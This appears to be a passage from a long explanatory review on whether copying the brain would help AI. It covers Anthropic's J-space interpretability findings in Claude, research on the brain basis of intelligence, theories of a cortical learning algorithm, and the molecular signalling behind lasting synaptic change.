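The global workspace assigned fixed importance scores without reading the other modules' contents. When Chen and colleagues gave it 200 different sets of contents, it produced the same "consciousness score" every time. A module named after the coordination of the brain's two hemispheres formed "associations" by spelling words backwards.

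A few modules contained a real algorithm that was disconnected or broken. After repairs, a planner that had solved 1 of 36 test problems solved all of them. Other modules had no real algorithm to repair. For example, the causal reasoning module decided which of two things caused the other by whether their correlation was positive or negative, which cannot show the direction of cause.

AI agents made the initial judgments about the code, and nobody measured how reliable those judgments were. But Chen and colleagues then ran experiments on 11 of the modules, and the results contradicted none of the judgments. They studied only one system in full, so they can't say how common the problem is.

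### A workspace that nobody designed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace in Claude, a language model that had not been built around one. Claude is made by their employer, Anthropic. Since people can usually describe what they are conscious of, the researchers searched for internal activity that made Claude more likely to mention a concept at some point, even if it wasn't about to.

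Claude breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each token it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. The final version of the list determines which token comes next. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the list at an intermediate layer would change the final list, both at that token and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 passages of text:

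$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final activation at the same token or a later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The researchers named their tool the Jacobian lens because a table of derivatives like this is called a Jacobian. To use it, they multiply an activation by $J_\ell$ and apply Claude's last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token. This gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make Claude say. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one passage for reasons specific to that passage.

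The lens associates each token with a direction, which is a particular pattern of change in the activation. The J-space consists of the activations formed by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations, and it carries meaningful content only in the middle layers, which start a little over a third of the way through the model.

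The text often does not contain what the lens shows there. In one test, the researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude copied the sentence, and the lens showed "nine" and then, some layers later, "seven".

### Swapping concepts

To test whether those words were only a by-product of calculations happening elsewhere, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept's direction with another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and Claude answered 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in two larger Claude models and 54 percent in a smaller one.

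This resembles the football test because "ant" is not the answer, and a later step has to turn it into a number of legs. But the pattern for "spider" might already have contained a trace of "eight", which the later layers would only have passed on. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that Claude identified the animal before it worked out the number.

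The researchers also tested whether different operations could use the same concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Over a wider set of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may not capture how it represents them.

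The J-space had far more influence on Claude's reports than its size would suggest. The researchers split Claude's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space, which carried 6 or 7 percent of the variation, and the remainder. They then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping only the J-space part for another concept's put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped only the remainder.

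Other tasks hardly used the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude said the passage was in French when asked what language it was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

A similar test used text with lines of roughly equal length. Claude has to track the length of each line to break lines in the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space while it did so, and altering the J-space didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. So Claude could use the same information in two ways, only one of which went through the J-space.

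### Suppressing the J-space

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, over a range of layers. They kept any word Claude was about to say, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its speech.

Claude remained fluent and could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative, tell whether a sentence was grammatical and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the directions over the widest range of layers. It also became worse than a smaller, intact Claude model at summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then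 on the page.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning, much like the one that workspace theorists describe in people. The boundary is sometimes unexpected, since removing the J-space sharply reduced performance on open-ended trivia questions but not on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The researchers say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need it, but then it would be true by definition that the model can do automatic tasks without it.

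Suppression is also limited as evidence because Claude learned to reason with these representations available, so removing them afterwards is bound to be disruptive. A network that had to learn without them might have found another way to solve the same problems.

### What two workspace theorists make of it

Dehaene and Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They are most interested in the fact that nobody built the division into Claude. Its original design had no separate workspace, and its training did not explicitly encourage one. They think the division appeared because it was useful, and that a global workspace may be a "universal computational solution" to the problem of flexible processing. The finding supports a theory that Dehaene and Naccache helped develop, and Anthropic was studying its own product, so both the commentators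 and the company have a stake in the result. However, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and inspect.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed further tests based on experiments with people, including one of whether the J-space helps to hold back an obvious response. Anthropic's researchers showed Claude a description that implied France without naming it, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. When they removed "France" from the earlier part of the J-space, Claude could still name the country when asked, but when asked for a different one, it wrongly named France about five times as often. The prefrontal cortex plays a similar role in people. Preliminary results from another test suggest that Claude needs the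 J-space to connect two words when other words separate them, but not when they are adjacent.

They also list several things that Claude lacks. The brain's workspace keeps itself active through recurrent loops, in which signals return to circuits they have already passed through. In Claude, information moves through the layers in one direction for each token. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because successive layers can carry out successive steps of a calculation, and Claude can read the words it has already written. But Claude has no activity between requests, whereas a brain stays active even at rest.

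Claude also lacks a body that occupies a place and produces signals of pleasure or pain. It has no lasting episodic memory (memory for particular events), because a conversation does not change its long-term connections. Dehaene and Naccache therefore doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time. Some of these gaps might matter more for consciousness than for intelligence.

### Working memory or global workspace?

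The J-space can be read more cautiously as a kind of working memory, not a true global workspace. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda accepts that there is compelling evidence for a "cognitive space" where models store intermediate results while processing a token. This claim is weaker than the one in the title of Anthropic's paper, though Nanda does not present it as a rebuttal.

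Global workspace theory requires more than storage, because separate specialists must compete for the workspace and all receive what wins. Gurnee and colleagues did not find clearly separate specialists in Claude, and they acknowledge that its broadcasting happens without recurrent loops. Every layer in a network like Claude can also read what earlier layers have written, inside or outside the J-space. A system that has to produce words might store its intermediate results in a format close to words simply because that format is convenient.

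One reason to call Claude's J-space a workspace is that the rest of the network responds strongly to it. In the middle layers, the next processing block amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Part of this amplification may come from the method, because the lens used to find J-space selects directions for their average effect on the model's later output. Gurnee and colleagues also identified a small group of components that pass J-space content from one token to another. Disabling these components reduced how often Claude could identify a concept planted in its J-space from 54 percent to 9 percent, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen components did not reduce it.

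There is also some evidence of competition. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and older ones dropped out. In another test, the researchers fed in a blend of two country names. The early layers represented the blend roughly in proportion, but from the layer where the J-space begins, the network tended to settle on one country or the other. This looks like the ignition that workspace theorists observe in brains. Dehaene and Naccache had originally named ignition as missing evidence, and the experiment partly fills that gap, but it does not show that concepts compete for entry as they do in a person.

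The essay *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* raises a different objection, that the J-space is an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". If that is right, we can't use the lens to determine whether Claude is conscious. But the swaps would still change Claude's answers, and the answers are what matter for building a more capable machine.

### What would copying add?

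Whichever name is right, ordinary training gave Claude a small set of representations that many operations share and that it uses to reason in several steps. This supports the view that something like conscious access is useful for intelligence. It also weakens the case for copying the mechanism from the brain, because if a function is useful enough, training may produce it without anyone designing it. Engineers had capable language models before they knew the J-space existed.

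Claude may not be an independent example of intelligence developing a workspace. It learned from human writing, which is full of people reporting their thoughts and reasoning step by step, and it may have picked up this way of organising information from them. Even so, it learned from what people wrote, without any measurements of their brains.

Training also doesn't guarantee the result, as the network that learned to relay shows. A designed workspace could still help if it made flexible reasoning more reliable or easier to learn. To show this, researchers would have to train comparable systems with and without a workspace, give both access to the same information, and check that the workspace caused any improvement.

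For now, engineers may learn more from the brain in the areas where Claude differs from it. The clearest example is lasting memory, which would allow the continuous learning that McCaleb hopes for. But that would be a reason to study how brains store memories, which engineers could do without a theory of consciousness.

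## Does human intelligence come from one region or one learning algorithm?

An engineer who wants to copy human intelligence could ignore consciousness and look for the source of intelligence. Some researchers have searched for a region or network that people use whenever they solve hard problems. Others think intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that runs throughout the neocortex. The evidence is strongly against a single region. The algorithm remains a serious possibility, but nobody has found it, and researchers disagree about what else a mind would need.

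### The multiple-demand network

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. General intelligence, or *g*, is the statistical factor that captures this tendency. It typically accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in scores on a mixed set of tests, according to *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026). Fluid intelligence is the closely related ability to solve unfamiliar problems when knowledge is of little help. Tests of it are often shape puzzles, such as choosing the figure that completes a pattern.

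The best-known candidate for a seat of fluid intelligence is the multiple-demand network. It consists of nine patches of cortex, most of them in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active when almost any task gets harder. The neuroscientist John Duncan and his colleagues have suggested that the patches have access to many kinds of information because they are spread out, and can combine it into a model of the task because they are strongly connected. In *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, Mione, Prins and colleagues (2026), including Duncan, scanned people and two monkeys as they moved their eyes to navigate a maze on a screen. All nine patches became active in the people. The monkeys showed activity in some similar places, but they had one large patch on the side of the frontal lobe where people have several, and only one monkey showed activity in the parietal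 lobe.

A scan can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it. Brain damage provides a better test. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, compared the test scores of 80 patients with estimates of how they would have scored before their injuries. Patients who had lost more of the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence. The correlation was −0.30, which means that damage to the network accounted for only about 9 percent of the variation in how much patients had lost. Damage to the brain's language areas, some of which lie beside the network, made no difference to fluid intelligence. It did make patients slower to think of words beginning with a given letter, which damage to the multiple-demand network did not, so the size of the injuries alone can't explain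 the results.

Two larger studies linked low scores to damage elsewhere. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave pattern puzzles to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and to 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy group, and those with damage on the right did worse than those with damage on the left. Scores did not depend on whether the damage included the multiple-demand network. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, calculated *g* for 473 patients from 23 tests. They linked low scores to damage in the left hemisphere, both around where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet and in the white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions.

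Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests and patients. Cipolotti and colleagues used a single nonverbal test and excluded people with language impairments. Sozer and colleagues used tests that included naming pictures, repeating sentences and reading words aloud, so an injury that affected language could lower many of a patient's scores at once.

The negative result for the multiple-demand network is also weaker than it sounds. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had injuries that missed the network entirely. Cipolotti and colleagues measured the network's involvement as the share of each patient's injury that fell inside it, so a tiny injury entirely within the network would count as 100 percent. Woolgar and colleagues used the volume of damage, which better reflects how much of the network a patient has lost.

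Even if all three studies had agreed on a location, an engineer could not conclude that the tissue there produces intelligence, because cutting white matter can lower scores by disconnecting intact regions. Ablation in AI systems has the same limitation.

### Connections across the whole brain

Ramsey Wilcox, Aron Barbey and two colleagues think that general intelligence depends on how the whole brain is connected, and that looking for a single location is a mistake. They tested their theory in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), using brain scans and test scores from 831 healthy young adults in the Human Connectome Project. They combined scans of each person's white matter with scans of spontaneous brain activity to try to predict the person's *g*. Models that used connections throughout the brain made better predictions than models limited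 to one network, according to Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*. Weak, long-distance connections were especially informative. High scorers also tended to have "small-world" brains, in which neighbouring regions are tightly connected and a short path links any two regions.

The small-world finding is in doubt. Molloy, Taxali and colleagues (2025), in *Regional, But Not Brain-Wide, Graph Theoretic Metrics Are Robustly and Reproducibly Linked*, tested 17 measures of brain organisation on 5,937 children and then on 847 adults. Intelligence was meaningfully related to measures of how particular regions connect to others, but not to measures of the whole brain, including small-worldness. The 847 adults also came from the Human Connectome Project, so the two teams reached opposite conclusions from much the same group of people. This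 may be because Molloy and colleagues used only spontaneous activity and did not include white matter.

Both teams nevertheless made their best predictions from connections all over the brain. In *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, Petrova (2026) reports that the regional measures in the data on children had only 36 to 39 percent of the predictive power of a model that used all the connections, of which there were more than 87,000. Some regions are more informative than others. In *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, which used data from 876 people in the same project, detailed connection patterns in the frontoparietal and default systems gave the best predictions. The default system is active when people think about things other than their surroundings.

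The largest of these studies also found that the effects are small. Buchanan and colleagues mapped the white matter of 38,824 people as a network of 85 regions. On their simplest measure, the number of fibre paths a computer can trace through a scan, 72 regions had a statistically significant relationship with *g*, and they were in every lobe. But the number of paths across the whole brain accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in *g*. Much of that was due to size, since people with bigger brains have more traceable paths. When the researchers corrected for each region's volume, the average regional effect fell from 0.10 to 0.03.

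These correlations describe differences between people, most of them healthy. If every healthy brain contained the same crucial mechanism, it would not vary from person to person, so it would not correlate with test scores. The findings are therefore good evidence that no single region explains why some people score higher than others, but they are much weaker evidence about any source of intelligence that all those people share.

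### Birds that solve problems without a neocortex

Studying other species avoids that limit, because they can differ from people in the mechanism itself. Birds are the most useful comparison. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived around 324 million years ago, and they have no six-layered neocortex. Yet according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots match the cognitive abilities of chimpanzees with brains that weigh between 1 and 25 grams, compared with about 400 grams for a chimpanzee's.

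The evidence for such claims includes *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, in which researchers gave young ravens tests designed for primates. The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests, though not on the spatial ones. Other members of the crow family seem to use past experience in a new role. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes an experiment with scrub-jays, which hide food and steal from one another. Jays that had stolen before moved their own food if another bird had watched them hide it, but jays that had never stolen did not.

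The corresponding part of a bird's brain is the pallium, which in mammals develops into the cortex. Researchers have recently found layers and columns much like those of a cortex in the bird's sensory areas. But in the nidopallium caudolaterale, which functions similarly to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, neurons form clusters instead of layers, as Maldarelli and Güntürkün explain in *Conscious birds* (2025). They suggest that layers are useful for processing sensory input, which arrives as a two-dimensional map, and that other kinds of processing don't need them.

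An engineer therefore has no reason to copy the six layers for their own sake. The case for a common algorithm still stands, because birds and mammals may run similar procedures on different anatomy. In both groups, the brain areas involved in complex thought have many neurons, a dense supply of dopamine and activity that keeps information in working memory. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* reports that birds and mammals evolved these features separately, which suggests that they are hard to do without. But the two groups may instead solve similar problems by different methods, and tests of behaviour alone can't rule that out.

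### The case for a single cortical algorithm

In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex does the same basic job. Two decades earlier, he had found that neurons in a narrow column running down through the cortex tend to respond to the same kind of stimulus. Columns throughout the cortex look broadly similar, with the same main types of neuron connected in similar ways. Mountcastle argued that the visual cortex handles vision and the auditory cortex handles sound mainly because one receives signals from the eyes and the other from the ears. His proposal led to the cortical uniformity hypothesis, which holds that all regions of the neocortex run roughly the same learning algorithm.

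The most famous evidence comes from ferrets. In the 1980s Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex received visual signals from birth. In 2000 Sur's laboratory reported that many neurons in the auditory cortex had come to respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and that neurons that responded to similar angles lay close together.

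A second experiment tested whether the ferrets could see with this tissue. The researchers rewired only one hemisphere. They used the normal hemisphere to train the animals to go to one spout when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. Then they flashed a light where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it. The ferrets mostly went to the spout for light, although the signals had gone to what would normally have been auditory cortex.

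In many people who have been blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the visual cortex in blind volunteers, and the volunteers made more mistakes reading by touch.

These findings show that the input to a piece of cortex strongly influences what it learns to do, but they don't show that its original wiring is irrelevant. The maps in the rewired ferrets were less orderly than those in a normal visual cortex, and the animals' vision was coarser. Vision and hearing are also fairly similar problems, since both involve finding patterns in sensory signals. Nobody has done an equivalent experiment for planning or language.

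Jeff Hawkins, who founded Numenta to reverse-engineer the neocortex, has proposed what the common algorithm might be. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that each of the roughly 150,000 columns in the human neocortex learns models of whole objects. A column that receives touch from a fingertip, for example, learns a coffee cup by recording what the finger feels at each location as it moves. This requires a reference frame, a kind of map fixed to the cup rather than the body. Many columns learn the same cup through different fingers or through the eyes. They then "vote" on what the object is, which is why a person who grasps a cup with the whole hand can recognise it without moving their fingers. Hawkins thinks people understand mathematics and politics in the same way, by moving through reference frames for ideas.

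Hawkins based the reference frames partly on grid cells, neurons in an older part of the cortex that keep track of where an animal is. Brain scans have found similar signals in parts of the human neocortex, but nobody has shown that every column has its own set of such cells, as the theory requires. Hawkins's colleagues have built a system called Monty that recognises household objects by moving a sensor over them, which shows that the method can work for objects. The theory's most important claim, that the method extends to abstract thought, has the least evidence.

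### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

An algorithm that can learn anything still needs something to determine what it learns. Steven Byrnes, who argued that engineers can copy a circuit's function without its biology, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind neuroscientist, describes Byrnes's theory at length in an essay for Asterisk.

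The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It is of little use at birth, but over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution fixed most of its rules in advance. It controls innate reflexes and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals, such as pleasure at food and warmth, or an interest in faces and voices. On this view, the learning subsystems of people and squirrels have much the same structure, and people learn to deceive one another while squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems differ.

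The theory has to explain how fixed rules could respond to things that evolution never encountered. For example, a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, even though the brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do.

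Marblestone used a spider to explain the process to Patel. The steering subsystem has its own crude visual system, the superior colliculus, which can detect something small and dark moving quickly towards the body. When it does, the person flinches. A Thought Assessor then learns which activity in the cortex came just before the flinch. It strengthens its connections to the neurons that helped predict the flinch and weakens the others. Neurons that represent spiders are good predictors, and they become active even when somebody only mentions a spider. So when the person is told there is a spider on their back, the Thought Assessor predicts a flinch and the steering subsystem reacts, even though the superior colliculus has detected nothing. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each predicting a different reaction, such as laughing, crying or getting goosebumps.

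Some biological findings fit parts of this theory. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to separate compartments of the fly's centre for learning, as they might if each compartment learned to predict something different. In young songbirds, some dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird is trying to learn. The bird must therefore calculate its own reward by comparing the note with a memory, and the signal changes when the bird sings to a potential mate instead of practising alone. These cases show that brains can have many training signals and that the signals can be complicated. They don't confirm that human brains connect instincts to concepts the way Byrnes proposes, and Marblestone says the details are far from validated.

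### A simple core that nobody has found

In his 2025 essay *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes claims that intelligence has a fairly simple core which AI researchers have yet to discover. He doesn't think language models already have it. He expects somebody to find it, probably within 25 years, though he isn't overwhelmingly confident.

Byrnes bases this partly on cortical uniformity and partly on what people can learn. People can learn rocket engineering, although nothing in their ancestors' lives closely resembled it, so evolution can't have given them special tricks for designing rockets. The algorithm must therefore rely on very general assumptions about the world, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things. Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm with so few assumptions can't be impossibly complicated.

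He limits the claim to this core and doesn't expect anyone to understand the brain's whole algorithm before superintelligence arrives. For example, the brain contains instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting, and an engineer can leave those out.

The argument works well against the idea that the brain has a separate inherited module for every skill, but it doesn't establish that the core learning algorithm is simple. That algorithm could contain dozens of different mechanisms for memory, attention, planning and analogy, all useful for learning almost anything. Rocket engineering also depends on mathematics, writing and tools that people accumulated over many generations and that no individual could have invented alone. Even if the algorithm is simple to write down, it could still be hard to discover.

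Marblestone instead places the undiscovered part in the brain's training signals. He divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two. They usually train a system with a mathematically simple objective, such as predicting the next word. He suspects evolution produced something much more elaborate, with different training signals for different parts of the brain, each active at a particular stage of development. Together they would form a curriculum that helps a child learn the right things in the right order.

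If he is right, rewards might help explain why people learn so much from so little experience. But many of the known examples involve species-specific behaviour, such as singing, mating or seeking company. A signal that makes young animals interested in faces would help them acquire social skills, without necessarily making them better at solving unfamiliar problems. Language models first trained to predict the next word have also gone on to do advanced mathematics, so a machine doesn't seem to need a rich set of innate drives for that. However, these models learned from text written by people who had such drives, and may have benefited from them indirectly.

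### How uniform is the neocortex?

In 1980 A. J. Rockel and colleagues counted the neurons in narrow columns of cortex from several mammals, including mice, cats and humans. They reported about 110 neurons per column in every region and species except the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many. Supporters of cortical uniformity often cited this result. In 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the number of neurons beneath a given area of cortex varies about threefold among primate species, which suggests that the cortex is less uniform than Rockel's team reported.

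Regions also differ in their layers, synapses and cell types. The fourth layer, which receives much of the input from the senses, is thick in the primary visual cortex and hard to make out in the motor cortex. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex of primates have far more synapses than similar neurons in the visual cortex. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared gene expression in eight regions of the human neocortex. They found the same broad groups of cells in every region, but in different proportions, and found some specialised types only in the primary visual cortex.

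Supporters can reply that the regions run one algorithm with different settings, much as engineers use the same training method for networks of different sizes and shapes. This is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because almost any anatomical difference could count as a setting. A more decisive test would be to check whether synapses in several regions follow the same rule when they change during learning. Marblestone told Patel that nobody knows what the cortex predicts or whether it learns the way artificial networks do.

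### What the cell atlases show

In December 2023 two teams published atlases of cell types in the entire mouse brain. They grouped cells by which genes were active in them, and both found around 5,000 groups, with most of the variety outside the cortex. Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and their colleagues found it concentrated in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. Hongkui Zeng's team at the Allen Institute similarly found relatively few but very different types of neuron in the upper part of the brain, and many closely related types in the lower part. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published an atlas of the human brain the same year, with 461 main groups and more than 3,000 subgroups. The older, deeper regions were again unusually diverse.

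Byrnes and Marblestone see this as support for the two subsystems. A general learner could reuse a few cell types and learn the details from experience. A subsystem with many innate rules would need many specialised circuits, and the genome would have to give their cells different identities so that they connect correctly.

The atlases fit this prediction well, but they also fit other explanations. The hypothalamus and brainstem control breathing, heart rate, body temperature, hormones and sleep, and they would need many cell types for these jobs even if they had no role in learning. The number of cell types is also a poor measure of an algorithm's complexity. A cortex with few types could run a complicated algorithm if the complexity lay in how its cells connect, which the atlases did not map.

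### More neurons, same algorithm?

If mammals share a cortical algorithm, people might be cleverer than other primates mainly because they have more cortex to run it on. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, roughly twice the estimates for gorillas and orangutans. Birds fit the same pattern. Their neurons are small and tightly packed, and *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many as primates with brains of similar size, with a larger share in the forebrain. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes that bird species with more neurons in the pallium also invent more new behaviours.

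The relationship between neuron count and intelligence is loose. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that it is too noisy to predict a species' behaviour, particularly when comparing distant relatives. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale's neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number. Either intelligence depends on more than the number of neurons, or people are very bad at recognising it in whales.

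*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* objects to the idea of the cortex as an "onboard computer" whose power depends on its size and whose operations can be detached from sensing, moving and feeling. This directly challenges the shortcut, which requires that kind of detachment. It is less of a challenge to Byrnes, who thinks a learning algorithm always works together with a system that steers it.

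Genetic changes unique to the human lineage give some support to the idea that human intelligence comes from having more cortex. The gene ARHGAP11B, for example, arose about five million years ago when part of an older gene was copied. It makes the cells that produce neurons multiply more before birth. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues added it to marmosets, small monkeys that naturally lack it, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded neocortex. A year later, Lei Xing and colleagues reported that adult mice with the gene had a larger cortex and did better on some tests of flexible memory. Another group of human-specific genes, NOTCH2NL, delays the point at which these cells stop dividing and become neurons.

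So a few genetic changes could enlarge the cortex without redesigning it, and the larger cortex could still function. But not every human-specific gene affects size. SRGAP2C makes synapses mature more slowly and lets neurons form more of them, which might change how the cortex learns. Nobody yet knows how much each gene contributed to human intelligence.

### Why thousands of gene variants can coexist with a simple algorithm

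Genetic differences between living people look much more complicated. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the DNA and test scores of 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues used years of schooling, which are easier to record than test scores, and found 3,952 associated variants in about three million people. A typical variant was associated with a difference of a week or two of schooling. Some of these associations reflect family and social circumstances rather than brain biology, but intelligence clearly doesn't depend on a single gene.

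A trait with thousands of genetic influences may still have a simple mechanism, because genetic studies measure what varies between people. If everybody has the genes that specify a core algorithm, those genes will not be associated with differences in test scores. The associated genes will be those that affect how well the algorithm runs, through factors such as the number of neurons, the insulation of nerve fibres, the supply of energy and general health, each of which depends on many genes. Similarly, many small faults, such as sticky keys, weak springs and corroded wires, can make a cash register slow or unreliable even though its procedure for addition is simple.

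*Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* describes one such indirect route. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants in one person's DNA. How efficiently twelve brain areas connected to the rest of the brain partly explained the relationship between people's polygenic scores for education and their intelligence. This suggests that some of the variants affect the quality of the brain's wiring, but it gives no reason to think that each variant adds a step to the algorithm.

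For the same reason, the genetic studies can't support the idea of a simple algorithm, because they would also miss a complicated mechanism that everybody shared. They do suggest that small adjustments affect performance, so an engineer who copied the right procedure might still have to do a lot of tuning.

### Which piece is missing?

Marblestone and Byrnes agree closely about the brain but disagree about what AI lacks. Marblestone accepts Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering systems, but thinks engineers already have good learning algorithms and need better training signals. Byrnes thinks the central learning algorithm is still undiscovered. He expects a machine with the cortical algorithm and the wrong rewards would be intelligent, but with motives quite unlike a human's. Hawkins also focuses on the neocortex, and thinks an intelligent machine could do without most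 of the drives and emotions that come from older parts of the brain. Marblestone expects to find the neglected part of the design in those older parts.

The shortcut's first premise is that an identifiable part or mechanism of the brain accounts for intelligence. This could still be true despite the disagreement, because one of these researchers could be right. But it is now plausible only if "mechanism" means an algorithm, since researchers looking for a region have reached a different answer with almost every method. That helps the shortcut in one respect, because an algorithm that runs in many places doesn't have to be extracted as a single piece of tissue.

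The premise fails if a learning algorithm and a set of training signals are both essential and AI has neither. An engineer would then have to find both the algorithm and the signals, and there might be hundreds of signals. Byrnes's proposals are specific enough to guide the search, but Marblestone thinks that refining and testing them would take brain-mapping megaprojects and new research groups, and that even with these it would probably take more than a few years.

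## How does regulation inside and around brain cells affect what they compute?

Anyone copying one of the brain's algorithms has to decide how much of the cell's chemistry is part of it. Chemical signals determine which changes in the brain last, and they can alter the behaviour of a whole circuit without rewiring it. The complexity objection rests on this evidence, much of which is solid. But an engineer may not need to copy the chemistry, because a long chain of molecular interactions sometimes does something simple.

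### From the synapse to the nucleus and back

Suppose a mouse explores a new cage, and one of its neurons receives a strong burst of signals. Most excitatory synapses use the neurotransmitter glutamate, which acts on two important kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open at once and make the neuron more likely to fire. NMDA receptors open fully only if glutamate arrives while that part of the neuron is already electrically active. They then let in calcium, which signals that the glutamate and the electrical activity coincided.

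Calcium activates kinases, enzymes that alter other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. Some kinases act at the synapse, which gains AMPA receptors and responds more strongly within minutes, without requiring any change in gene activity. But if a drug stops the neuron from making new proteins, the extra strength fades within hours, so a lasting change usually needs new messenger RNA from the nucleus.

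A synapse can be far from the nucleus, since dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input, can span hundreds of micrometres, according to *Neuronal activity-regulated gene transcription*. Part of the signal travels electrically, opening calcium channels near the nucleus when the neuron fires. Another part travels more slowly, in proteins that move from the synapse to the nucleus.

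In the nucleus, kinases activate transcription factors such as CREB, which turn on the immediate early genes, the first genes to respond to a burst of activity. CREB and two other factors work together on a stretch of about 100 DNA letters near one of these genes, Arc. *A new era for functional labeling of neurons* reports that the three factors have a much stronger effect together than any has alone.

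Early genes do different jobs. FOS encodes another transcription factor, which joins with a partner protein and changes the activity of later genes, according to *Mapping of c-Fos Expression in Rat Brain Sub/Regions Following Chronic Social Isolation*. The Arc protein goes to synapses, where it helps remove AMPA receptors, which weakens the synapse's response. *AMP-activated Protein Kinase Controls Immediate Early Genes Expression Following Synaptic Activation* reports that mice without Arc have normal short-term memory but form long-term memories poorly.

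| Step | Approximate time after the burst |
|---|---|
| Calcium enters through NMDA receptors | Milliseconds to tenths of a second |
| Kinases become active | Seconds to minutes |
| Kinases switch on CREB and other transcription factors | Minutes |
| The cell copies early genes into RNA | Starts within 5 minutes; RNA peaks at 30 to 60 minutes |
| The cell makes proteins from that RNA | Protein peaks at 60 to 90 minutes and is gone within about 4 hours |
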